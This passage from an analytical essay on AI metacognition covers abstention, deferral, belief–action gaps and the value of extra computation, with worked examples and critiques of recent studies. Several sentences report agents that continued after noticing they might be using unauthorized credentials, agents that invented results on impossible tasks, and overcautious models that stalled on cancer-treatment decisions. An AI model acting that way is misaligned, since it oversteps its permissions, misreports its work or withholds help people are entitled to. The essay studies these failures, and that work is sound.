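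A doctor's time is also limited. If the doctor can review only 200 of the 500 questions, the system should send the ones where a doctor's judgment adds most. Sending the least confident cases first would fill the whole quota with the questions at 0.30, some of which may have no answer that anyone could find. Deferring more cases can also reduce $q$ if a reviewer with a long queue spends less time on each one.

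Choosing where to send a question requires identifying why the system is uncertain. Liu and colleagues describe clinical systems that should say "I don't know" and direct a case to a clinician when the evidence conflicts, when information about the patient is missing, or when the question is outside the system's scope. A clinician can often obtain the missing information, but may be just as unsure as the system when the evidence conflicts. If the dog's weight is missing, the system should ask the owner for it rather than refer the case to a specialist, and if the question is about last week's news, it should search the web. All of these cases could produce the same confidence of 0.30, so a system that routes them needs a monitor that can distinguish the reasons for uncertainty.

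## The gap between knowing a limit and acting on it

Chow's rule specifies when a system should abstain, but nothing makes a language model follow it. A system that can detect its errors will do better only if its decisions depend on the error signal and its response gives a better result than leaving the answer alone. Arguments for metacognitive AI often assume that both conditions hold, but either can be false.

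### The MIRROR experiment

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether 16 language models considered their own weaknesses when deciding what to attempt. Each model answered questions in eight domains, such as arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social reasoning. Wang classed a domain as weak if the model's accuracy there fell below its own median. The models then worked on 597 agentic tasks, each with two parts from different domains. On each part, a model could answer alone, use a tool or defer. The main measure, the confident failure rate, is the share of weak-domain parts that the model answered alone and got wrong.

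| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| Model has no information about its scores | 0.600 |
| Model sees its own scores by domain | 0.605 |
| Model sees its scores and an instruction to act on them | 0.514 |
| Outside program enforces deferral in weak domains | 0.143 |

Showing models their scores had no significant effect. The instruction lowered the rate by nine points, a statistically significant drop, so Wang overstates the result in the abstract by saying that only the outside constraint works. Wang concludes that the bottleneck is control, not monitoring. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) agree in *Agentic Cognitive Depth* and call for a separate layer above the agent that monitors the whole run and intervenes when something goes wrong.

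The large drop in the last condition is partly a result of how the measure counts failures. A deferral never counts as a failure, so a program that stops a model from answering in its weak domains lowers the failure rate regardless of what the model knows. In another analysis, Wang deferred every part in a weak domain, and the rate fell to 0. Deferring the same number of parts based on the model's confidence left the rate at 30–32%. But this comparison favors Wang's method, because the measure counts failures only in weak domains, while a confidence rule defers parts across all domains.

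Task completion is a better test. Wang reports it for 11 of the models, and the number of wrong answers follows by subtraction:

| Per 100 task parts | No information | Enforced deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Answered by the model | 89.8 | 45.7 |
| Answered correctly | 32.4 | 21.0 |
| Answered wrongly | 57.4 | 24.7 |
| Passed on | 10.2 | 54.3 |

Enforced deferral removed 32.7 wrong answers and 11.4 right ones. If a right answer earns one point and a deferred part scores zero, deferral raises the total score whenever a wrong answer loses more than about 0.35 points. The domain scores were moderately informative. Deferring the same number of parts at random would have left about 16.5 right answers instead of 21, but the error rate on the parts the models still answered fell only from 64% to 54%.

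Wang puts the whole system's success rate at 75.3%, up from 42.6%, by assuming that every deferred part is solved. In a sample of 540 deferred parts, the people and tools that received them were right only 50.2% of the time. With a recipient who is right half the time, the success rate rises only from 37.3% to 47.5%. About 39% of the deferrals were unnecessary.

Whether the models ignored something they knew is harder to establish. The scores came from Wang's tests, so they are third-person knowledge in the sense of Yax and colleagues. The paper's evidence that the models had this knowledge themselves is weak. Its "MIRROR gap", which it reports as positive for every model and interprets as overconfidence, is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy in two question formats, so it could not have been negative. A second index is supposed to be negative when a model "knows better than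 it acts":

$$\text{KDI}=\text{gap}-(1-\text{confident failure rate})$$

A model that never failed confidently would get a strongly negative score on this index. DeepSeek-V3, which failed confidently on every weak-domain part, scored highest of the 16 models. Wang treats the index as secondary, and the results in the first table do not depend on it.

The models are also old, all dating from 2024 or 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only leading proprietary model among them. Some baseline figures are unstable too. When Wang reran 100 tasks with more random token sampling, Mistral Large's confident failure rate without any information was 0.260, compared with 0.907 in the main experiment.

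### Agents that notice a problem and carry on

*Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on ordinary command-line and customer-service tasks that had been changed so that it could not properly complete them. One task, for example, asked the agent to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of the 64 changed command-line tasks (84.4%), but it also stopped, gave the right reason and avoided inventing a result in only 26 (40.6%). Because the lower figure counts only runs that met all of these requirements, the difference is not purely a failure to stop, but it is too large to dismiss.

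The same failure has occurred outside benchmarks. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's investigation of a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorized, but the activity continued.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, looked for this gap inside a model. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, move through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Probes on the model's activations estimated its belief $q$ about the state of the grid, including its own position. From the moves it chose, the researchers also inferred how much it valued each state, written $g(s)$. If action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $T(s,a)$, the belief–action gap is

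$$R=\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\bigl[g(T(s,a'))\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\bigl[g(T(s,a))\bigr]$$

$R$ is the expected value that the model gives up by choosing $a$ instead of the action that looks best given its belief. $R$ averaged 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it could reason first, even though its belief about the state, as measured by the probes, was less precise after reasoning. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped the model make better use of the information it had, without improving that information.

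The size of this gap depends on rough inferred values. With four moves to choose from, these values predicted only 29.2% of new moves made without reasoning and 45.2% of those made after reasoning. Some of the apparent gap may therefore be error in estimating what the model prefers. A few individual cases are easier to interpret. In three of them, the model chose to move in a direction even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that a wall blocked the way.

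Another difficulty in measuring what a model knows but does not use is that the measures of knowledge and use may not be comparable. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) trained a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B that separated hazardous from benign clinical cases with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts one figure from the other to get a gap of 53 percentage points, but only the share of hazards flagged depends on the threshold for flagging a case. A model that ranked the cases very well could still miss most hazards if it flagged only extreme cases.

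Models can also fail to act on what they know because they are too cautious. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer treatment decisions. In 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, depending on the model, they identified the right next step in their reasoning but did not follow it in their final decision. The most cautious models had the largest gaps. Where guidelines allowed several treatments, they would list an acceptable one and then ask for more information. A small gap does not prove good judgment, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest because it committed to a decision more readily, often to the wrong one.

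### Decisions that follow confidence

Barkan and two colleagues reached almost the opposite diagnosis from Wang's. They offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for working code and charging $1 for code that failed. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The contracts were chosen so that the models could complete half of them on average. Accepting or declining them all would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly which ones it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

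Nearly all the models' decisions fitted a threshold on their stated chance of success, so they acted consistently on their confidence, but that confidence was too high. Claude Sonnet 3.5 began to decline more contracts after seeing its own failures, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half. Its profits rose, although it had become no better at telling which contracts it could complete. GPT-4.1 also saw its failures but hardly changed its behavior, and it made roughly no profit.

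The design made it easy for the model to keep its decision consistent with its estimate. It had to write its chance of success and then its decision on the same line, so the decision could follow from the number. The prompt also stated the penalty and urged the model to decline when unsure. An agent may have neither a written estimate nor a stated penalty during a long task. These aids may explain much of the disagreement with Wang, whose models also did better when they had an instruction as well as their scores.

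Confidence can influence a model's decisions even when the model does not write it down. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) altered models' activations and measured how often they then abstained. Changes in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect on abstention, and changes in how the models used confidence accounted for another 26%. But the four models' abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82% before any intervention.

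Christopher Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* measured how much models use an internal signal of confidence when nobody asks them for a confidence rating. In the delegation game, a model decides whether to answer each question or delegate it to a teammate whose earlier results it has seen, with the goal of maximizing the team's correct answers. Ackerman compared these choices with the model's earlier results on the same questions, controlling for visible clues to difficulty such as topic and length. The partial correlation never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. It reached nearly 0.5 for the best model when Ackerman replaced the earlier results with the spread of the model's answer probabilities, a closer measure of the signal the model might be using.

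The models' choices also reflected habits and misleading clues. OpenAI's models nearly always leaned toward answering, and some models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. Several delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions.

A team gains from the model's self-monitoring only if it does better than its stronger member would alone. Only the team with Claude Sonnet 3.5, the same version that learned to decline Barkan's contracts, did better, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

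In a second game, Ackerman told the model that its previous answer to a question was wrong, without showing it the answer, and asked for a different one. To do this reliably, a model has to work out what it would have said and then avoid saying it. Ackerman compared the results with those from a neutral prompt, which said the earlier answer had been lost in transmission. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. Models that did well in one game did not reliably do well in the other, so estimating confidence and avoiding an expected answer may be separate skills.

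Making agents better at acting on their confidence would not help much if that confidence were a poor guide to success, as it may be during long tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents' confidence fell by similar amounts on tasks they completed and tasks they failed. An agent that gave up whenever its confidence fell would therefore abandon tasks it could have completed as well as those it would have failed.

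### Finding an error without being able to correct it

Even a system that always acts on a good error signal may not improve. In *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025) prove several results about this for classifiers. They study rules that flag a label as suspect under some condition, such as when a car classifier outputs both "Toyota" and "US". The system can then drop or replace the label.

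Suppose a classifier labels 100 images "cat", and 80 of them are cats. A rule flags 20 of the 100 labels, and 15 of those are wrong. This is a good detector, since it finds 15 of the 20 errors and three-quarters of its alarms are correct. If the system drops the flagged labels, 75 of the remaining 80 are right, and precision (the share of "cat" labels that are right) rises from 80% to about 94%. The theorem gives the same figure. With $P$ for the original precision, $q$ for the share of labels flagged and $d$ for the share of flagged labels that are wrong, the change in precision is

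$$\Delta P=\frac{q}{1-q}\bigl(d-(1-P)\bigr)=\frac{0.2}{0.8}(0.75-0.20)=0.1375$$

Dropping the flagged labels therefore raises precision whenever they are wrong more often than the classifier's "cat" labels in general. Here, it would do so even if only 25% of them were wrong. But the system now finds 75 cats instead of 80, and dropping labels can never increase that number.

The system could try to recover what it has lost by relabelling the flagged images. Suppose that the 20 images, all labelled "cat", show 5 cats, 3 dogs and 12 other animals, with no more than four of any one kind. Relabelling them all as "dog" would gain 3 correct labels and lose 5, so the number of correct labels would fall from 80 to 78. No other single label would do better than "cat". Shakarian and colleagues explain that a trained classifier has usually already chosen the most probable label, so if nothing else distinguishes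 the flagged images, the next most probable label is likely to be worse.

The number of possible labels makes a large difference. If every image showed either a cat or a dog, the 15 wrongly labelled images would all show dogs, and relabelling the 20 images would bring the number of correct labels to 90. This fits an earlier experiment with five classes, where correction was less effective at recovering missed cases.

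The formal limit on relabelling concerns the label that receives the images. Relabelling flagged images as "dog" cannot raise that label's precision unless dogs make up a larger share of the flagged images than of the images already labelled "dog". Suppose 90 of 100 existing "dog" labels were right. Adding the 20 flagged images, 3 of them dogs, would leave 93 right out of 120, or 77.5%. Chuprov and colleagues cite this work in acknowledging that accurate error detection may lead to worse overall performance. However, lower precision for one label does not imply fewer correct labels overall. If 8 of the flagged images were dogs, the precision of "dog" would still fall, to about 82%, but the total number of correct labels on the original 100 images would rise from 80 to 83.

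A simple calculation covers overall accuracy for any kind of replacement. Let $n$ be the number of flagged answers, $d$ the share of them that are wrong, and $r$ the share that are right after replacement. The system had $(1-d)n$ right answers among them and now has $rn$, so the change is

$$n(r+d-1)$$

Replacing the answers helps only if $r+d>1$. In the example, $r=0.15$ and $d=0.75$, so replacement changes the number of correct answers by $20\times(-0.10)=-2$. A second classifier that got 30% of the flagged images right would be enough to raise accuracy. EDCIM can work with a monitor whose precision is only 0.488 if the more powerful language model gets more than 51.2% of the flagged cases right. In each case, $r$ has to be measured on the flagged cases, which may be harder than most.

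### Control inside and outside the model

Training can narrow the gap between what a model works out and what it does, but the evidence is modest. *PaperGuide* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read scientific papers, then tested it on a separate game in which it had to compute a score for each of three options and pick the best. When its computation was right, it chose the right option 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the original model and about 33% for random choice. Both models usually got the computation wrong, so the trained model computed and chose correctly in only 8.3% of steps.

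Training can also weaken control, as the late decline in Tülu 3's abstention suggested. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports a similar loss under standard fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and proposes an extra stage in which the model learns to judge which of two reasoning paths is more trustworthy. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes a related method that rewards a model for judging its own performance accurately. The paper applies this method to the confidence models express in their sentences, which is useful for monitoring, but it leaves open whether the models' later actions change.

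Chen and colleagues changed the model's harness but not its weights, using an automated search over prompts, control flow and stopping rules. When the search rewarded only correct stopping on impossible command-line tasks, the score rose from 45.3% to 93.8% on the tasks used in the search. Such a gain needs checking on new tasks. In customer service, a harness selected the same way still handled only 8 of 32 new impossible tasks correctly, while the number of possible tasks it solved fell from 19 to 9 out of 32. When the search also rewarded completing possible tasks, the resulting harness still solved 19 of them and handled 10 impossible ones correctly. Each task was run only once, so the two extra successes on impossible tasks could be chance.

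Chen and colleagues also tried a harness that itself wrote the notice abandoning the task. A simple scoring rule credited it with 53 of the 64 command-line tasks, but they rightly score it 0 as a test of the agent's judgment, because the agent wrote none of the notices. Which part of the system stops the work matters little to a user who needs it to stop.

Outside control works better for limits that developers can measure in advance, such as a weak domain or an action too dangerous to take without approval. Developers can inspect the rule, and the agent cannot simply overlook it. But a rule based on domains treats every question in a domain alike, which is one reason so many of MIRROR's deferrals were unnecessary. It would also miss an obstacle that appears only after the agent opens a file. The agent is better placed to detect that kind of limit, as GPT-5.5 usually did.

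The agent could report obstacles, and a program could stop the work whenever it did. This might have stopped the agent in up to 54 of the 64 command-line tasks. That is an upper limit because the researchers scored the agent's reports using hidden information about the real obstacle, and a program in use would have to recognize a report without it. The program would also stop some tasks that could be completed, because the agent would sometimes report an obstacle that wasn't there.

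## When further computation is worth its cost

When a controller flags an answer as doubtful, it can stop or compute further by writing more reasoning steps, drawing another sample or calling a larger model. Replacing flagged answers increases the number of correct ones when $r+d>1$, but this condition leaves out the computation needed to produce the replacements. To account for it, the controller has to estimate how much further computation would improve the decision and weigh that improvement against the resources used.

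### The value of a computation

The statistician I. J. Good raised this question in 1952. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) credits him with distinguishing Type I rationality, which follows decision theory however long the reasoning takes, from Type II, which also accounts for the time and effort that reasoning takes. In 1968 Good proposed using Type II rationality to control a chess program's search. Matheson independently reached the same idea that year by extending the theory of what information is worth to a decision-maker. Eric Horvitz applied it to medical decisions in the late 1980s. In work collected in 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action with uncertain results and used this model to control game-playing programs.

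Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, give the idea a precise form. Let $s$ stand for everything the system has computed so far, and $\mu_i(s)$ for the expected value of action $i$ given $s$. If one more computation costs $c$ and leads to a new state $s'$, its value is

$$\text{VOC}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_i \mu_i(s')\bigr]-\max_i \mu_i(s)-c$$

The first term is the expected value of the best action after the computation, averaged over its possible results. The second is the value of the best action now. A computation that cannot change the choice of action has a value of $-c$, however much information it provides.

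Horvitz and two colleagues illustrate this with a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program has to recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. If her lungs are failing, delay could lead to cardiac arrest, but unnecessary ventilation could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. Ventilation is the better choice when the probability of respiratory failure is above some threshold. The program calculates upper and lower bounds on this probability and narrows the gap between them, which halved about every 36 seconds on a computer of the time.

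If the threshold is 0.3 and the bounds after 72 seconds are 0.45 and 0.70, every value in the range favors the ventilator, even though the program hasn't calculated the exact probability. More computation would only delay treatment. In sample cases, Horvitz and his colleagues found that the program could settle the decision well before it finished the calculation.

When the benefits are more gradual, the controller has to find the point where they no longer cover the cost. Horvitz (1990), in *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, works through a case in which an answer improves quickly at first and then more slowly, while every second of delay costs the same. On a scale of 100 points, the value after $t$ seconds and the best time to stop are

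$$100(1-e^{-kt})-Ct,\qquad t^*=\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{100k}{C}$$

where $k$ is the speed of improvement and $C$ is the cost of a second's delay. At $t^*$, another second of computation adds exactly as much as it costs. Suppose that $k=0.1$ and that the controller takes three seconds to work out when to stop. The alternative is a timer that always stops after 30 seconds.

| Cost of a second's delay | Best computing time | Value with the controller | Value with the timer |
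|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 46 s | 94.1 | 92.0 |
| 1 point | 23 s | 64.0 | 65.0 |
| 2 points | 16 s | 41.8 | 35.0 |

When the penalty is 1 point per second, the timer is close enough to the best time that the controller's three seconds lose more points than they save. The timer is therefore the better choice if all cases are like this. The controller does better when some cases are much more urgent than others.

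### Easy, medium and hopeless questions

Questions can also differ in how much they benefit from more computation. Suppose a right answer is worth 100 points, a wrong answer is worth 0, and another pass over a question deducts 4 points.

| Questions | Share | Chance of being right, before → after | Gain from a pass | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 0.95 → 0.97 | 2 | −2 |
| Medium | 30% | 0.60 → 0.80 | 20 | 16 |
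| Hopeless | 20% | 0.05 → 0.06 | 1 | −3 |

Another pass is worthwhile only for the medium questions. Giving one to every question gains an average of $0.5(-2)+0.3(16)+0.2(-3)=3.2$ points per question. A perfect controller would give one only to the medium questions and gain an average of $0.3\times16=4.8$ points per question.

Low confidence alone is the wrong reason to recompute an answer. A controller that recomputes every answer with a confidence below 0.5 uses all its passes on the hopeless questions and loses 0.6 points per question. Raising the cutoff to 0.7 adds the medium questions and gains 4.2 points per question, but the controller still wastes passes on the hopeless ones. The mistake is worse when computation is scarce. When there are only enough passes for a fifth of the questions, starting with the least confident answers loses 0.6 points per question, while using the same passes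 on medium questions gains 3.2.

The controller needs to predict how much more computation will improve an answer, which differs from the chance that the answer is already right. In this example, it could simply recompute answers with a confidence between 0.1 and 0.9. That rule is less reliable for real questions, because the same confidence can have different causes. A model might be 60% confident because it rushed a calculation, or because the question leaves out a fact it needs, such as the dog's weight. More reasoning could help only in the first case.

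The perfect controller beats always computing by 1.6 points per question, so monitoring has to use up less than that to be worthwhile. A probe that reads activations the network has already computed should stay well under this limit. Semantic entropy with ten samples would exceed it, because the samples would subtract 40 points if each took as much computation as a pass.

A monitor that makes mistakes has even less to spend. Let $h$ be the share of medium questions it selects, $f$ the share of the other questions it selects by mistake, and $m$ its own cost. It beats always computing only if

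$$4.8h-1.6f-m>3.2$$

With $h=0.8$ and $f=0.1$, the left side is $3.68-m$, so the monitor's overhead $m$ has to be below 0.48 points. A monitor that misses more than a third of the medium questions can't beat always computing, even if it has no overhead and never selects the wrong question.

### Computations that pay off only together

A system that estimates the value of one computation at a time can stop too early. Hay and colleagues call a controller myopic if it assumes that the next computation will be its last, and they point out that it often takes several computations to change a decision.

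Their model applies to a game program choosing between a familiar move, which wins 70% of the time, and an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar move's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so its expected chance is 50%. In this example, a win is worth 100 points and each simulation of the unfamiliar move deducts 0.5. One simulated win would raise the move's estimated chance to two-thirds, which is still below 70%. Because no single simulation can change the choice, the myopic controller, which considers only the next simulation, values it at −0.5 and stops.

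After two simulated wins in a row, the estimate would be 75%, and switching moves would gain 5 points. This happens a third of the time. The program needs the second simulation only if the first is a win, so the value of the plan is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times5-\bigl(0.5+\tfrac{1}{2}\times0.5\bigr)\approx0.92$$

Hay and colleagues prove that the myopic controller may stop too early but never too late, because whenever it continues, an optimal controller would too. They also prove that the average number of computations an optimal controller performs is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In this example, a program that knew in advance which moves would win could win 85% of the time instead of 70%, so perfect information is worth 15 percentage points. At half a point per simulation, the limit is an average of 30 simulations.

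An individual decision can take much longer than the average. In another of their examples, the unfamiliar move wins either a third or two-thirds of the time, so a simulated win and a simulated loss cancel out exactly and return the controller to its initial beliefs. If a simulation was worth running then, it is worth running again, however much computation the system has already used. With bad luck, an optimal controller can therefore use more computation on a decision than the decision is worth.

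The value of a computation also depends on the system's other options. Hay and colleagues describe one option worth either −1.5 or 1.5 and another worth either 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability. Each check subtracts 0.2 from the payoff. With only these two options, checking the first one first gives an average net gain of 0.05, compared with 0.01 for starting with the second. Adding a safe option worth exactly 1 reverses the order, with gains of 0.14 and 0.20. A controller therefore can't give each computation a fixed priority. For example, if a doctor becomes available to take difficult cases, it may be worth spending more computation on different questions.

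Despite these problems, one-step estimates can work well. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), call the assumption behind them "untenable in general", but used it in a program that plays the board game Othello. The program soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way, so the advantage came from better choices about which positions to examine.

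### When allocation is harder than the task

A controller that looked further ahead would avoid the myopic mistake but could easily use more computation than it saved. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) shows that allocating computing time can be hard even when the controller knows exactly what each hour will achieve.

In one example, a newspaper company receives its orders at midnight and needs delivery routes for three cities by 5 a.m. It has default routes and a program that can improve them. With five hours, the best plan is to spend three on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5 units. With six hours, the best plan is to spend all six on the third city, which saves 4. A controller that assigned one hour at a time would miss this plan, because the third city's routes improve little until late in the search.

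Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this kind of problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem is easy if each additional hour always helps less than the one before, since the controller can keep giving the next hour to the city where it saves most. Returns usually diminish eventually, but many programs have a setup phase that produces no improvement. The proof does not rule out methods that are fast when the number of time steps to assign is modest, so allocation may often be manageable in practice.

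Uncertain results complicate planning. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a robot that can dig at one of three sites, which may hold gold, silver and copper respectively, but has time to test only two of them first. It should start by testing for silver. If it finds silver, it should test for gold next, because copper is worth less than silver. If it finds no silver, it should test for copper. In problems of this kind, even choosing the first test is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

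*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that plan while the world changes, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. Finding the best times to plan and act takes appreciably more computation than solving the original planning problem, and may even require running the planner to the end, which defeats the purpose of deciding when to stop. Their practical method estimates the next improvement from how quickly the planner's bounds on the cost of its plan are tightening. Each estimate ignores later opportunities to plan, but the method makes a new one at every step, so the agent can still continue planning. In artificial test problems, the method did best where controlling the planning time had the most potential to help. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) addresses the harder problem of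 agents that must also learn how their environment works, and it too uses approximate solutions.

Even with a simple controller, a system has to divide its time between preparing to solve a problem and solving it. Horvitz and Breese, in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (1990), looked for the best division. Suppose a problem takes 60 seconds to solve as it stands, and $t$ seconds of preparation shorten this to $60e^{-t/10}$. The total time is then

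$$t+60e^{-t/10}$$

The total time is lowest, at about 28 seconds, with 18 seconds of preparation and 10 of solving. After 40 seconds of preparation, solving would take only about one second, but the total would be 41. If the controller takes three seconds to find the best division, the total rises to 31, which is still about half of the original 60.

Breese and Horvitz, in *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks* (1990), tested this approach on belief networks, which the intensive-care program also used. They found that the value of optimizing the division depended on how harmful delay was. Saving half a minute could matter a great deal when a patient can't breathe, but hardly at all when a program runs overnight.

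### The regress and bounded optimality

The system could also have considered whether the controller's three seconds were worth spending. That would have taken time too, as would deciding whether to consider it. Han-Ti Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014), observes that people stop this regress at some finite point every day. The philosophical problem is to explain why stopping there is rational.

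According to Horvitz, the regress is a serious threat if controlling how a problem is solved is always at least as hard as solving it, but designers can build controllers that consider only a few features and use little computation. They can also do the analysis in advance and store the result as a simple rule. In *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, Conway-Smith (2026) proposes that practice similarly turns people's effortful monitoring into automatic routines. Horvitz acknowledges that a system with no level above its controller still relies on an implicit judgment that the controller is worth running.

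Designers can test this judgment by comparing whole programs. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), define an agent as bounded-optimal if its program does as well as any program could on the same machine in the same environment:

$$\ell^*=\arg\max_{\ell\in L_M}V(\ell,M,E)$$

$L_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V$ is the expected utility of running program $\ell$ on that machine in environment $E$. A program's monitor uses the machine's time, so $V$ already accounts for it. In the example with easy, medium and hopeless questions, a program that never makes another pass gains 0, one that always does gains 3.2, and one with a perfect monitor that carries a 1-point penalty gains 3.8. The designer can choose the third program without adding another level of control.

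Russell and Subramanian contrast this with perfect rationality, which requires the best action at every moment. No real machine can achieve that in a complex environment, because choosing takes time. A chess program that eventually found the right move would be of little use if it took $10^{50}$ times too long. A bounded-optimal program always exists for a finite machine. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that such a machine can run only a finite set of programs, and at least one of them must do as well as any other.

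The definition does not include a method for finding that program. Russell and Subramanian construct bounded-optimal agents for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as their illustration, and propose a weaker standard that may be easier to meet. Finding the best program is far out of reach for anything as complicated as a language model, and designers have limited time too. Bounded optimality therefore moves some of the regress to the design stage, where it does less harm because a designer chooses a program once and the program may run millions of times. Bounded optimality also allows the best program to have no monitor at all.

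A bounded-optimal program will sometimes choose an action when a little more computation would have found a better one. Philosophers disagree about whether such an action is rational. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, describes one approach that judges behavior by the rationality of the deliberation behind it, and another that weakens the standards for rational action. He defends a third, which assesses deliberation and action separately. On that view, running the program can be rational even if some of the actions it produces are not.

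### An objective that includes the controller

Chuprov and colleagues express the tradeoff as a quantity for the designer to minimize:

$$\min_{w,w'}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{c_i\sim\pi_{w'}}\Bigl[\text{loss}\bigl(x_i,f_w(x_i;c_i)\bigr)+\alpha\,\text{cost}(c_i)\Bigr]+\beta\,\lVert\pi_{w'}\rVert$$

- $x_i$ is one of $N$ cases, and $f_w$ is the object-level system, with adjustable parameters $w$.
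- $c_i$ is the mode in which the system handles the case, such as a small or a large model.
- $\pi_{w'}$ is the controller, with its own parameters $w'$. It chooses the mode using the case, the system's monitored state, or both, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over its choices if they involve chance.
- The loss measures how bad the result is, and $\alpha$ converts the cost of computation into the same units.
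- $\lVert\pi_{w'}\rVert$ is the complexity or overhead of the controller, and $\beta$ sets how much it counts.

In the example, the loss is 100 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and another pass adds 4.

| Policy | Accuracy | Average loss | Cost of passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never make another pass | 66.5% | 33.5 | 0 | 33.5 |
| Always make another pass | 73.7% | 26.3 | 4.0 | 30.3 |
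| Perfect controller | 72.5% | 27.5 | 1.2 | 28.7 plus overhead |

The perfect controller has the lowest total as long as its overhead is below 1.6. It is 1.2 percentage points less accurate than always making another pass, but it avoids 70% of the additional passes. If the same number of additional passes were assigned to questions at random, accuracy would be only 68.7%. Whether metacognition makes a system more accurate therefore depends on whether the systems being compared use the same amount of computation.

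Chuprov and colleagues argue that a controller can "pay for itself" through lower costs on particular cases. The formula shows what this would require but not how often it happens, which they leave to future research. The overhead term adds a single amount for the whole controller, but a monitor that draws more samples on difficult questions uses more computation on those questions, and a designer would have to measure and include this. The formula also requires values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and it accounts for the seriousness of a mistake only if the loss does.

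They think the case for a controller is stronger during training, because the benefits last for the model's lifetime. If choosing better training examples used a million points of computation and the model later answered ten million questions, the overhead would be 0.1 points per question.

### If computation keeps getting cheaper

Chuprov and colleagues also consider the objection that computation will become too cheap to be worth managing carefully, which they call the "scale is all you need" stance. The example gives this objection some support. In this table, the best simple policy is to make another pass on either every question or none, and the last column shows the most that a perfect monitor could be worth.

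| Cost of a pass | Gain from the best simple policy | Gain from a perfect controller | Most a monitor can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 (always) | 6.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.2 (always) | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 7.2 | 0 (either) | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| 12 | 0 (never) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 0 (never) | 0 | 0 |

The system might as well make another pass on every question when the penalty per pass is 1 point, but at 20 points no pass gains more than the penalty. Monitoring is most valuable between these two penalties, where always making another pass wastes a lot of points and never making one misses a lot of gains.

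Falling prices don't necessarily move a system toward the top of this table, because developers can use cheaper computation to do more of it. If one more pass becomes almost free, they may consider a hundred more passes, or a team of agents, and then have to decide whether that larger amount is worthwhile. Money is also only one consideration. In the intensive-care example, delay harms the patient however little the computation costs.

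Chuprov and colleagues reply that metacognition does more than save resources, because reasoning about uncertainty should make systems more robust at any scale. They add that better use of resources would make AI more affordable and accessible, and reduce its environmental impact.

Work on abstention gives the argument from robustness some support. Even if passes were free, the system in the example would get 26.3% of its answers wrong and would still need a monitor to identify which ones to withhold. Kirichenko and colleagues found that giving a reasoning model more tokens made it more accurate but no better at declining unanswerable questions. However, this is a reason to monitor answers so that a system can abstain or defer, and it would apply even if the system always used as much computation as it could. The case for adjusting computation to each question still depends on computation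 being costly and on a monitor that can identify, using little computation, which questions will benefit.

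## How computation is allocated in practice

Engineers have built controllers that vary how much computation a network does internally, which model handles a task, and how long a model reasons. These controllers differ in the signal they use and in how much work the system has done before that signal is available.

| Mechanism | What varies | Usual signal | When the signal arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
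| Early exit | Number of layers | Probabilities read partway through the network | After some of the layers |
| Cascade | Whether a larger model also answers | Confidence in the small model's answer | After the small model has answered |
| Router | Which model answers | The text of the question | Before any model has run |
| Adaptive reasoning | Number of reasoning tokens | Confidence or stability of the current answer, or a habit learned in training | Before or during reasoning |

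### Stopping partway through a network

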